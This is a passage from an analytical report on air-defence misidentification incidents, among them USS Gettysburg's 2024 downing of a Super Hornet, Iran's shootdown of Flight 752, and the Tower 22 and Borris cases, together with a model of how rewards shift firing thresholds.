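There is little evidence that the American changes worked. The absence of further Patriot launches in 2003 proves little, since crews had lost permission to fire. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of later Patriot software, mostly when a test went off script and operators faced something new. The Army had added material to its courses without making them much longer, and it still moved people out of the control cabin before they became expert. Hawley does not give error rates from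 before and after the changes, so his account cannot establish whether the mistakes became less frequent.

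## USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy jets returning to their carrier, the Harry S. Truman, in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed an F/A-18F Super Hornet moments after its crew of two had ejected. The other narrowly missed a second jet. The cruiser's crew thought both aircraft were cruise missiles. The Gettysburg's screens showed the jets only as unknown contacts, and people decided that they were hostile, whereas in 2003 Patriot's software had put a false missile symbol on the screen.

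Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation. The Navy released his 152-page report in December 2025 with heavy redactions, and Marine Corps Times used it to write a detailed account of the night.

### The night of the attack

The Truman's strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts) had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier to fight the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking merchant ships there. The Gettysburg followed on 18 December. It was the senior Aegis ship in the region and therefore responsible for the group's air defence, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank.

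The Truman's jets took off at about 5 p.m. GMT on 21 December for the carrier group's first strikes on the Houthis. The Houthis responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. The carrier group shot down two of each, a US official told TWZ. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

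The fighting lasted several hours, and Business Insider reports some confusion about whether it had ended. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

At 11:25 p.m. the cruiser fired its first missile, at a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets. The jet's crew saw the launch and assumed the missile was aimed at a drone they had been looking for, until it turned towards them.

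The crew of a second Super Hornet, which had recently taken fuel from the first, saw the explosion and then another launch. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot lit the afterburners and put a hand on the ejection handle, then waited because the missile's motor had burned out. The missile passed one to two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

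The public learned in stages how many aircraft were involved. Central Command's first statement mentioned only one (Fortune, 2024). In January 2025 Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, said that the ship had fired on "F/A-18s" (Breaking Defense, 2025). The third jet became publicly known through the investigation.

### How the safeguards failed

The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. Sailors on duty at the consoles told investigators that old replies stayed on the display and that replies in Mode 5 sometimes did not appear. Mode 5 is an encrypted form of IFF that only friendly units can answer.

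Its failure may also have disabled a final automatic check. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes the check in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He writes that the ship automatically challenges the target in Mode 5 before any launch, and the missile system will not fire if the reply is correct. Eyer wrote in early 2025, months before the Navy released its report, and relied on unofficial information.

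The Link 16 data link should have provided a separate check. Its performance on the Gettysburg had worsened noticeably in the preceding weeks, and on the night of the incident it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Eyer had heard two explanations, that the jet was not transmitting and that the cruiser's computer was holding up Link 16 identification messages. The investigators listed these messages among the ship's own deficiencies, which favours the second explanation.

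A third system, the Cooperative Engagement Capability, shares radar data among ships and aircraft. Eyer says that it was out of action, that the crew knew this and did not report it, and that it would have prevented the shooting if it had worked.

He also says that one program in the ship's combat system was delaying Mode 5 replies, Link 16 positions and reports from the electronic warfare operators. If he is right, a watchstander who saw neither an IFF reply nor a Link 16 position could have counted two independent signs of an enemy when the same software fault had caused both.

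The cruiser had recently returned to service. American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025) notes that it was the first ship to emerge from a years-long modernisation programme. Eyer believes the Navy rushed the programme's delivery and did not tell the crew about its faults.

The Gettysburg's helicopter was landing as the jets returned. The crew reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar for the landing and restored it only shortly before the missile launches. According to Eyer, at least one operator had already received a correct IFF reply from the first jet. When the radar detected the jet again, someone identified it as a "Vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming hostile missile. If this is accurate, the crew had identified the jet correctly and then lost that identification along with the track.

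An E-2D Hawkeye, which carries a large radar to watch the sky around the fleet, was overhead, but its radar also had a fault. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists this fault and the IFF malfunction among the causes, but also says that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with that list.

The watch also changed while the jets were on their way back. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. This was probably the most damaging gap in their knowledge. In the earlier example, a silent transponder had a likelihood ratio of 100. If a fault on the ship hides half of all friendly replies, the ratio falls to about 2, and silence becomes very weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. The operators' screens would have looked the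 same with or without the fault.

### Almost five minutes without an order

At 11:25 p.m. the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

The investigators found that for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain, who stands watch for the strike group's admiral, gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire. TWZ reports that people did call for a ceasefire, but that others ignored or did not hear them. Both accounts could be true if the callers had no authority to give the order.

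The Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute of each other, so most of the delay came after they had left the ship. A very quick order might have prevented the second launch, and a "hold fire" might have stopped a missile already in flight. After that, the continued lack of an order mainly endangered the third jet.

Under the Navy's system of command by negation, a subordinate acts without asking while a superior watches and can cancel the action. As in Patriot's automatic mode, the action therefore goes ahead whether the superior approves, is confused, or assumes that the air defence ship knows more. The investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. This was a demanding standard, because the admiral had about a minute to recognise the first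 mistake and get an order through.

Watchstanders had better opportunities to intervene before the first launch, and the investigators' criticism of the lack of "forceful backup" applies mainly to those. In the Navy, forceful backup means telling a colleague or superior that they are about to make a mistake, and insisting until they respond. The investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not provide this backup.

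Eyer gives two examples. A woman aboard the carrier announced on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not persist. On the Gettysburg, an operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and apparently reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking. The computer delayed the message. Both identified the jet correctly but reported it in a way that was easy to miss. The training the Navy developed after the Vincennes disaster had aimed to prevent this kind of failure.

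People who have barely worked together find it harder to speak up forcefully. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. A shortage of tankers on the US East Coast had cut a ten-day exercise for the group to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they had moved down a list of tasks without time to learn from what went wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training, of forceful backup and of cohesion across the group among the contributing causes.

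The Gettysburg's crew had also taken no part in planning the strikes. Members of the watch team did not understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing had prepared an air defence briefing, but the group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and it did not reach every unit.

### Whether this was automation bias

Investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for trusting information from the ship's technology too much, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. This sounds like automation bias, although no account describes the computer recommending that the crew fire. The screens showed the jets as unknown, which fairly reflected what the system had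 established.

The crew's mistake was therefore closer to an omission error than to an ordinary commission error. Like the students in Skitka's flight simulation, the watch team missed something that the equipment had not pointed out, in this case that the aircraft were friendly.

The strict definition of automation bias requires contrary evidence and time to use it. The investigators found that the strike group as a whole had both, and that the evidence included "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets to be friendly. But different people held different pieces of the evidence. A student in the simulation could look at a gauge and chose not to, whereas the officer on the Gettysburg who decided whether to fire may never have heard about the IFF reply or the radar emissions. The definition therefore fits him poorly.

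The watch team's trust in IFF is easier to criticise. The operators on duty did not know it had failed that night, but several watchstanders told investigators that it often failed. That experience gave them good reason to treat a missing reply as weak evidence and ask the carrier by radio.

Another explanation does not depend on trust in the equipment. Observers on the ship believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. If so, nothing still in the air should have sent a friendly reply, and even a watchstander who knew everything about the IFF fault could have concluded that the remaining tracks were enemies. In the firing formula, that belief puts the odds that a track is friendly close to zero, so even weak evidence of hostility is enough to justify a shot.

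The two mistakes reinforced each other. A working IFF system would have shown that friendly jets were still flying, and a correct count of the jets would have made the missing replies look suspicious. Part of this can reasonably be called automation bias, but the miscount came from unanswered messages and a plan the crew did not understand.

### Judging the captain's decision

Eyer's account suggests that the crew did not need proof that a target was hostile before firing. He writes that the strike group was under an air attack warning, in which the defending ships were to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". This is the same standard as "weapons free", so a missing friendly reply was enough to let the crew fire.

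The watch team believed that the jets were cruise missiles, which was plausible in the circumstances. A jet coming in to land flies towards the carrier and loses height, as a missile aimed at the carrier might. When radar coverage was restored, aircraft that had been in the air for hours may also have looked like new arrivals. Speed could have helped the team tell jets from missiles, because a jet slows down to land and a cruise missile does not.

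The investigators did not accept that any of this justified the captain's decision to fire. They judged that the decision was wrong given the "totality of information" available to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he could have understood and reduced the risks from the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared watch team.

This finding is compatible with the explanation that IFF replies were missing. An order to fire on anything not identified as friendly is safe only if the ship can identify friendly aircraft. A captain whose IFF keeps failing has reason to require another check, even when the order allows him to fire.

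The standard is still harsh, because the information "available" to Hodges seems to include things his team had not told him. The investigators wrote that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. If Eyer is right, Hodges also did not know about the software faults.

However, Hodges's call to his superiors that evening about the jets' change of task counts strongly against him. He knew that the plan for friendly aircraft had changed, so he had a specific reason to ask the carrier which of them were still flying. Waiting for an answer was risky, because a real cruise missile could have killed many people on the carrier, but the investigators thought there was enough time to prevent the mistake.

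The investigators did not blame Hodges alone, and concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote when he approved their report that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. Eyer had predicted that the Navy would blame one captain. Wikoff's admission makes that prediction only partly right, although the report criticised Hodges most strongly.

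### Software, training and a change of captain

A senior Navy officer told reporters in December 2025 that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shooting on fixing deficiencies in the Aegis system. Another officer said that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue", that the Navy had found it "across the board", and that the software correction was still under way. More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, so other crews may also have relied on missing IFF replies that were equally poor evidence of a hostile aircraft.

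The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives, led by the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units so that they could change their practices. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for including lessons from such accidents in future training.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Marine Corps Times and TWZ say the Navy "relieved" him, which can mean either a dismissal or a routine handover. The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not say whether he was removed for cause. Eyer says the Navy did not fire him. Officials said they had held others accountable but refused to give details. Accounts by the aircrew had reached social media before the report came out, and investigators said the aircrew were upset because they saw little accountability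 and no action to prevent another shooting.

It is unknown whether the changes have worked. In August 2026, CAPSS was still discussing the known faults the ship had deployed with, and there appear to be no public figures on how often crews have misidentified friendly aircraft since the changes. A senior Navy official told reporters in December 2025 that he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had dealt with everything that might go wrong.

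Better software should make IFF replies disappear from the display less often, but crews would still need a clear on-screen warning when IFF stops working. The warning would let a watchstander who has just come on duty tell whether an aircraft did not reply or the ship could not receive its reply.

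## Mistakes during air attack alerts: Tehran 2020, Jordan 2024, Denmark 2025, Kuwait 2026

The crew of the Gettysburg fired after hours of real fighting. In Tehran, nearly five years earlier, an Iranian missile operator shot down an airliner while waiting for an American attack that never came. An alert makes people readier to fire, fills radio networks with traffic, and sends launchers and soldiers to unfamiliar positions. Mistakes or suspected mistakes have since occurred at a US base in Jordan, at a Danish firing range and over Kuwait. No computer is known to have supplied the wrong identification in any of these four cases. The evidence is much more detailed for Tehran than for the other three.

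### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

At about 2 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It was retaliating for a US drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the United States to strike back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and positioned mobile missile launchers around Tehran, but it kept the city's international airport open. A little over four hours after the missile attack, one of those launchers shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off. All 176 people aboard died.

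Iran gave its account in a short factual report, the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), and a final report in March 2021. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) examines the final report claim by claim, using classified intelligence and public sources. Neither government was neutral, since Iran was explaining the conduct of its own armed forces and 55 of the dead were Canadian citizens. Iran did not give the Canadians access to the launcher's recorders, which could settle several of the disputes.

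The launcher was a Russian-made Tor-M1, which NATO calls the SA-15. The vehicle carries its own radar and missiles, has a range of 12 to 16 km and normally needs a crew of three or four. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army, operated it. The times below are local and come from the Canadian report's timeline, which takes most of them from Iran's reports.

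| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 04:00 | The military takes over the approval of departures from the airport |
| 04:54 | According to Iran, the launcher moves 100 metres and loses its alignment with north |
| 05:55 | Flight 752 gets clearance to start its engines, after a request to the military |
| 06:07 | According to Iran, the launcher's crew switches it from standby to operation |
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off |
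| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the aircraft |
| 06:14:19 | According to Iran, he tries to report it to his coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The flight recorders register the first explosion |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. By Iran's own timeline, the operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and 20 seconds after trying to call the centre. He had very little time, but enough to try the centre again.

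### How the launcher produced a false bearing

The crew of a Tor-M1 has to align its navigation system with north. If they get this wrong, the direction of every object on the display is off by the same angle. Iran's factual report puts the error in Tehran at 107 degrees, and its final report at 105.

According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran, Flight 752 was approaching from a bearing of 143 degrees, roughly southeast, on a course of 309 degrees, roughly northwest. Adding the 107-degree error to the bearing gives 250 degrees, where the operator saw the aircraft. Adding it to the course gives 416 degrees, or 56 after a full circle. Binnie (2020), writing for the defence publisher Janes, noticed that the map in the organization's report also gives 56 degrees, although its text gives 52.

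A perfectly aligned launcher would also have shown an object coming almost straight at it. An aircraft at 143 degrees would have to fly a course of 323 degrees to pass directly over the launcher, and Flight 752 was only 14 degrees off that course. On the rotated display, the direct course would have been 70 degrees, and the aircraft was again 14 degrees off.

The object came from the direction of the international airport, so an airliner was the obvious explanation, but the display showed it coming from the southwest, which the operator would have associated with Iraq and an American counterstrike. Hajizadeh said that the air defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and told every unit to be vigilant. Those warnings must have made a threat from the southwest seem even more likely.

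Missile experts told the Canadian team that the misalignment should not have affected the aircraft's displayed speed or climb. As with Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, a steady climb was a good sign that the aircraft was not attacking. But the team could not establish how precisely this launcher showed altitude. In one passage of its report, the team writes that a Tor-M1 in good condition should let its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. In another, it writes that the system cannot easily do so by itself. How much blame the operator deserves for the misidentification depends partly on which passage is right.

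Other possible checks were also weak:

- **IFF:** the airliner's transponder was working, but Russian military interrogators may use a different radio band from civilian transponders. The Government of Canada could not determine whether this launcher had a compatible interrogator, or any at all. If it had none, silence from the aircraft meant nothing.
- **Camera:** the Tor-M1 has an optical tracking system that might have shown the airliner's flashing lights. It was dark, however, and the glow near the horizon could have interfered.
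- **Marked air lanes:** some countries with older missile systems draw civilian routes on the radar display by hand. On a misaligned display this could have made matters worse, because the airliner would have appeared far outside its lane.

None of this fits automation bias well. The launcher's display would normally have shown an unidentified object, and by Iran's account the operator himself classified it as a threat. He relied on a wrong bearing, apparently without knowing it was wrong. The strongest possible contrary evidence is an altitude reading, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check its quality.

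### Lost contact and a launch without approval

Iran's final report says that the operator sent the target's details to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through and does not appear in the centre's recordings. The Government of Canada could not confirm that he ever tried to send it. Hajizadeh suggested either jamming or a clogged network. Iran's military prosecutor later said that theories of electronic attack lacked solid evidence. The Canadian government thought overload was more likely, either because the network lacked the capacity for a night of high alert or because the people at the centre had too many messages to handle. It also noted that a network failure should have affected other launchers, but Iran has not reported that it did.

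Under IRGC rules, an operator who could not reach the centre and had received no order was not allowed to fire. This is stricter than American doctrine, which lets a battery crew that is cut off decide whether to fire. The Iranian rule meant that a launcher that had lost contact could not defend itself or the city against a real cruise missile. But it should have protected Flight 752, even though the launcher was misaligned and the operator was mistaken.

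In Tehran, the rule requiring human approval before a launch failed because the operator could fire without it. The equipment had no safeguard to prevent this, or none that worked. By contrast, the standby setting on Patriot launchers in 2003 was a physical barrier.

He also had a second chance to stop. After the first missile exploded, the radar was still tracking the aircraft, and he fired again 13 seconds later. Firing one missile, checking the result and firing again is an accepted procedure, though the Canadian experts said that many air defence units launch two missiles together before checking. They also thought he could have stopped the second missile from hitting by cutting off its radar guidance, but there is no sign that he tried. By then he was probably checking whether he had destroyed the target and no longer considering whether it was hostile.

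### Where Iran and Canada disagree

The two governments agree on more than the tone of their reports suggests. Both say that the operator misidentified the airliner and fired without approval. Canada considers a misalignment likely and found no evidence that anyone planned or ordered the attack. They disagree about who else was responsible, and much of that disagreement depends on when the launcher was switched on.

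Iran says that the launcher was on standby until 06:07. The Canadians doubt this, because a crew expecting cruise missiles would be unlikely to leave its radar inactive for more than an hour. They also doubt that moving the launcher only 100 metres would have misaligned it, since such short moves do not normally require recalibration. They think it had probably been operating for most of the six hours since it arrived at midnight. Nine airliners left the airport during the night before Flight 752, four of them after 04:54. If the operator had reported those aircraft from the wrong direction, his superiors should have noticed and stood him down.

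This argument depends on the Canadian case against the standby claim. The last departure before Flight 752 was at 05:39. If the radar was on standby until 06:07, Flight 752 was the first airliner to leave the airport while the radar was operating, and nobody could have found the fault from the earlier departures. The Government of Canada partly concedes this, saying that a radar on standby would have reduced the chance of discovering the misalignment. It is less careful in its executive summary, where it says that multiple contacts between the launcher and its command were very likely even if Iran's account of the move is correct.

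If the Canadian version is correct, there must also be a reason the earlier aircraft survived. The coordination centre may have told the operator that they were civilian, and he may have fired on Flight 752 when he could not get the same help. But a centre that identified four misplaced airliners should have noticed the error in their positions. In the Iranian version, the operator had a live radar for less than eight minutes and had seen no comparable aircraft. This is a simpler explanation for the mistake, but that does not make the standby claim true, and Iran has published no data to support it. The launcher's recorders would show which account is correct.

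If the standby claim is true, chance also played a part. Flight 752 left late because its crew had to unload baggage to reduce the aircraft's weight. FlightGlobal notes that the aircraft began its take-off run about four minutes after the launcher changed mode, and that Iran's investigators do not seem to have explored the effect of the delay. If the aircraft had left a quarter of an hour earlier, it might have passed the launcher before the radar was on.

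The two reports also differ in scope. AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* quotes the final report's statement of cause, which begins with the launch of the two missiles. Iran's investigators treated the military's decisions as outside their remit, so they did not examine the operator's training, his supervision or the conduct of the rest of his crew. The Canadians had unconfirmed information that he might have been an instructor on the Tor-M1. If so, inexperience would be a poor explanation for his error. Iran has indicted ten officials, but at the time of the Canadian report it had not said who they were or what they had done.

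Canada puts more weight on the decision to leave the airport open. Iran's military had rated the risk of misidentification as very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border and high on four air routes in the west, but low for departures from Tehran. Controllers cleared traffic from the western routes at about 05:15, reasoning that there would be no time to divert airliners once an American attack began. Canada argues that the same reasoning applied to Tehran, where the IRGC had placed launchers under the flight path. Iran issued no warning to airlines before the shootdown. The US aviation regulator had barred American carriers from Iranian airspace at 03:40, citing the danger of misidentification, but its notice did not go to the Ukrainian airline.

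The Canadian argument is convincing, and it doesn't depend on the disputed standby claim. Closing the airspace would have kept the airliner off the operator's display, so its safety would not have depended on his judgement, the radio or the alignment of the launcher. Iran's only protective measure for these flights was military approval before departure. Flight 752 received its clearance about 20 minutes before the launch. This could protect the aircraft only if the operator knew about it, and it is unknown whether anyone told him.

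### Four failures with one cause

The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran describes a chain of four failures: the misalignment, the lost message, the wrong identification and the launch without permission. It says that preventing any one of them would have kept the airliner from becoming a target. Needing four failures makes the system seem well protected, which may help explain how Iran's military could rate the risk as low.

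But such protection is strong only if the failures are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the four has a one in 20 chance of occurring on an ordinary night. If they are independent, all four will occur together once in 160,000 cases. Now suppose that a high alert raises the chance of three of them to one in two, because the network is overloaded, the operator expects an attack, and he fears what will happen if he waits. All four would then occur together once in 160 cases, making the accident a thousand times more likely even though every safeguard is still in place.

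Iran's first assessment apparently left out operator errors and what its final report calls "transient conditions". The military later added them but still concluded that flights leaving Tehran had been safe and needed no further protection. The loss of the aircraft did not change that assessment, and it is hard to see what evidence could have. The factual report says that new military measures have reduced the chance of another such accident to an "improbable level", but it does not describe the measures.

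### The drone at Tower 22

An alert can also fail to prevent the opposite mistake, which is taking an enemy aircraft for a friendly one. On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, a US military installation in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding dozens. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, reported a possible explanation from two unnamed US officials. An American drone was returning to the base as the enemy drone flew in at low altitude. According to preliminary accounts, people at the base may have confused the two and so did not try to shoot the enemy drone down.

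If that is what happened, the crew failed to engage the attacking drone because they misidentified it. They were expecting a friendly drone, so they had a reason to assume an approaching drone was harmless. They could also have assumed that an attacker close to a returning drone was friendly, the reverse of "guilt by association". They could have caught the error by counting, because two approaching drones would have been one more than expected.

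But counting works only if the radar detects both drones, and low-flying objects are harder to detect. The defenders may have mistaken the attacker for their own drone, or they may not have seen it in time. Both explanations are consistent with nobody firing, but only the first is a misidentification. If the defenders misidentified the drone, American drones would need reliable transponders or fixed return routes and times. If they didn't see it in time, they would need a better radar or a different site for it. Neither problem would justify a general order to shoot at approaching drones more readily, because that would mainly destroy American ones.

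The officials' explanation deserves caution because it came only a day after the attack. The first official account of Flight 655 was wrong, and Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit Flight 752. The early account of Tower 22 was less self-serving because it admitted a mistake, but officials gave it before they had finished investigating.

### Forty-three shots at Borris

In Denmark in September 2025, soldiers may have mistaken an airliner for a drone without using radar. Unidentified drones had appeared over Danish airports and over Skrydstrup air base, where Ukrainian pilots were training on F-16s. On the evening of 28 September, soldiers at the Borris firing range in western Jutland fired 43 shots at what they took to be another drone. The military later said they had been protecting Ukrainian pilots at the range.

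The first official report put the shooting at 20:20, about ten minutes after an airliner had passed overhead. The soldiers were said to have fired at an object 150 to 200 metres above the range. Michael Hyldgaard, the chief of defence, told reporters that nobody had fired on a manned aircraft. The Danish broadcaster TV2 then found witnesses and records that did not fit, which sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) summarises:

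| Time | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 20:05 | A witness, Michael Knuhtsen, sees the aircraft, by his own account |
| 20:06–20:07 | Flight-tracking data show a Widerøe Dash 8-400 passing over the range at 2,800 metres |
| 20:09 | Another resident, Helge Madsen, writes in a message: "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp" |
| 20:15 | Knuhtsen calls the police to report gunfire and a suspected drone |
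| 20:20 | The shooting takes place, according to the first military report |

The message and the telephone call are the strongest evidence because they do not depend on anyone's memory of the time. Both came before the shooting was supposed to have started. If Madsen was describing the same 43 shots, the soldiers began firing no later than about three minutes after the airliner passed over, and possibly while it was still overhead.

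Jeppe Bruus, the defence minister, asked the military to review the incident again. In a revised report later in 2026, the military admitted that the soldiers had fired earlier than it had stated. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the news agency AFP, the military now says that the soldiers may have been firing while a civilian aircraft was passing. It maintains that they believed they were firing at a drone. Both statements could be true if the soldiers mistook the airliner for a drone.

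The flight-tracking data can show only that an airliner was overhead, although the broadcaster's article says the data identified it as the soldiers' target. There could also have been a drone, and a witness who saw an aircraft's lights and then heard shots would naturally connect the two. The airliner is still a plausible target, because the earlier time removes the military's main reason for ruling it out.

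An observer on the ground can mistake an airliner at 2,800 metres for a drone at 200, because an object's apparent size depends on its distance as well as its actual size. A Dash 8-400 has a wingspan of about 28 metres. From directly below at 2,800 metres, it looks as wide as a two-metre drone at 200 metres. At 450 km/h, it also crosses the sky at the same rate as a drone at 200 metres flying at about 32 km/h. In the dark, an observer sees little more than lights and has almost nothing from which to judge distance. Someone who has been hearing about drones all week may then assume the lights are close enough to belong to one.

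A soldier who estimates a height of 200 metres has therefore assumed that the object is small. The estimate is not independent evidence that the object was a drone, although the first report used it to distinguish the target from the airliner.

Sound would have helped a little. It takes about eight seconds to travel 2,800 metres, so an airliner's engine noise seems to come from well behind its lights, whereas a low drone's noise seems to come from the drone itself. The flight-tracking data that later showed the timeline was wrong would have been a better check. Flight 752 was also broadcasting its position normally when the first missile was launched. A live display of civilian flights can warn soldiers within seconds that an airliner is overhead, and they can use it without a missile system. However, it cannot prove that an object is a drone, and it does not show aircraft whose transponders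 are off.

At Borris, waiting for that check would have done little harm unless the drone was about to attack, whereas shooting was risky whatever the target was. Aviation experts cited by sUAS News warn that a bullet fired upwards can travel up to five miles and kill someone when it comes down. Police were still investigating in July 2026, using radar data and witnesses' photographs and video.

### The American jets over Kuwait

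The loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in 2026, during the war with Iran, is the least well documented of the four cases. A Kuwaiti F/A-18 reportedly shot them down soon after a deadly drone strike. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* calls the incident friendly fire. Citing unnamed sources, it reports that about a month after one of the pilots ejected over Kuwait, a surface-to-air missile hit his jet over Iran and rescuers had to go in after him.

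If the report about the F/A-18 is right, the error needs a different explanation from the one in Tehran. A drone strike gives a pilot good reason to expect more drones, but it is weaker evidence that a fast jet is hostile. Iran does not fly F-15s, so a clear view of the aircraft should have been enough to identify it as friendly. At long range or in poor light, the pilot would have had to rely on radar, IFF, the data link or a controller on the ground, and any of these could have failed or passed on someone else's mistake.

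The pilot may have misidentified the three aircraft separately, with some opportunity to reconsider after each shot. He may instead have identified one jet as hostile and treated the others as part of the same formation. In that case a single error led to all three losses, and a rule requiring a fresh identification before each shot might have saved two of the aircraft.

Claims that artificial intelligence played a part in the shootdowns are unproven. Supporting them would require a record that an automated system had labelled the F-15Es hostile, and evidence that the pilot or his controller had acted on that label. A false "hostile" symbol on the pilot's display would not be enough alone, because the same symbol would appear if a person at another station had entered the label and the data link had passed it on.

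## Rewards and penalties for shooting targets down

Armed forces often reward people for shooting down enemies and discipline them for letting enemies through. Either practice can change how much evidence a crew wants before firing, even if the equipment and threat stay the same. The firing formula counts rewards as part of the value of a right kill, which the earlier example set at zero.

### Adding a reward to the formula

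The crew's threshold was 2 when the penalty was 100 for shooting a friend and 50 for missing an enemy, and half of all tracks were hostile. Suppose the commander now gives the crew a reward of 20 for each kill he accepts as genuine. The crew also claims a kill for any friendly aircraft it shoots down, and he wrongly accepts half of those claims.

Shooting down a hostile aircraft now earns the crew 20 on top of the damage it prevents, so the denominator rises from 50 to 70. Shooting down a friendly one earns an average reward of 10, so the crew's net loss falls from 100 to 90. The threshold drops to 90/70, or about 1.3. The crew now fires on 13% of friendly aircraft, up from 9%, and 81% of hostile ones, up from 74%.

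The army still counts the loss of a friendly aircraft as 100. By that measure, its total losses rise by only about 4%, because the crew also stops more enemies. A commander who looked only at overall results might not notice that the crew was shooting down nearly 50% more friendly aircraft than before.

The table varies both the reward and the checking of claims.

| Reward per accepted kill | False claims accepted | Threshold | Friendly aircraft fired on | Hostile aircraft fired on |
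|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.00 | 9% | 74% |
| 20 | None | 1.43 | 12% | 79% |
| 20 | Half | 1.29 | 13% | 81% |
| 20 | All | 1.14 | 14% | 82% |
| 25 | All | 1.00 | 16% | 84% |
| 50 | None | 1.00 | 16% | 84% |
| 50 | All | 0.50 | 26% | 91% |

With a reward of 50 and no checks, the crew fires on 26% of friendly aircraft. If the commander rejected every false claim, that would fall to 16%, the same as if the reward were halved without checks. At a reward of 100 with no checks, shooting down a friendly aircraft carries no net penalty, so the crew has reason to fire at everything. Rejecting every false claim at that reward would leave a threshold of 0.67, so the crew would still need some evidence before firing.

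Even perfect checking does not bring the threshold back to 2, because real kills still earn the reward. The commander could add a penalty for shooting friends, but if he discovers only half of those cases, each penalty must be 100 to cancel a reward of 20.

Rewards have a larger relative effect when enemies are rare. If 10% of tracks are hostile and the crew knows it, the reward of 20 nearly doubles the share of friendly aircraft fired on, from 0.7% to 1.3%, when half of false claims are accepted. Out of 1,000 tracks, the crew would fire on about 12 friendly aircraft instead of six or seven, and stop 41 enemies instead of 33.

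Punishing misses works the same way. A penalty of 20 for each enemy that gets through raises the bottom of the fraction to 70, which gives a threshold of 1.43, the same as a reward of 20 with perfect checking. If superiors punish the crew for letting any intruder escape, even a harmless one, the value of rightly holding fire falls to −20 and the threshold falls to 80/70, or 1.14, the same as for a reward paid without any checks.

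These figures may overstate the effect on real people. In the experiment with squares of dots, extra points moved people's thresholds only about a quarter as far as they should have. A reward could also make a tired crew watch the screen more carefully, which would reduce both kinds of error. A crew that fears blame for shooting down a friendly aircraft may start with a threshold well above 2, and a modest reward could then move it closer to the best threshold.

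### Flight 007 and the fear of letting an intruder escape

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 near Sakhalin Island, north of Japan, and killed all 269 people aboard. The Boeing 747 was flying from Anchorage to Seoul. Its pilots had left the autopilot on a compass heading and did not know that they were about 360 miles off course or that they had crossed Soviet territory.

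In *Closing the File on Flight 007*, Sayle (1993) describes how Soviet radar operators confused the airliner with an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane. They had been following the RC-135 under the track number 6065, but the track faded as the plane turned for home. When the airliner appeared in roughly the same area, the operators gave it the same number and noted that it was unidentified. Fighters took off to intercept it over the Kamchatka peninsula but ran low on fuel, and the command centre there warned Sakhalin that a probable RC-135 was coming.

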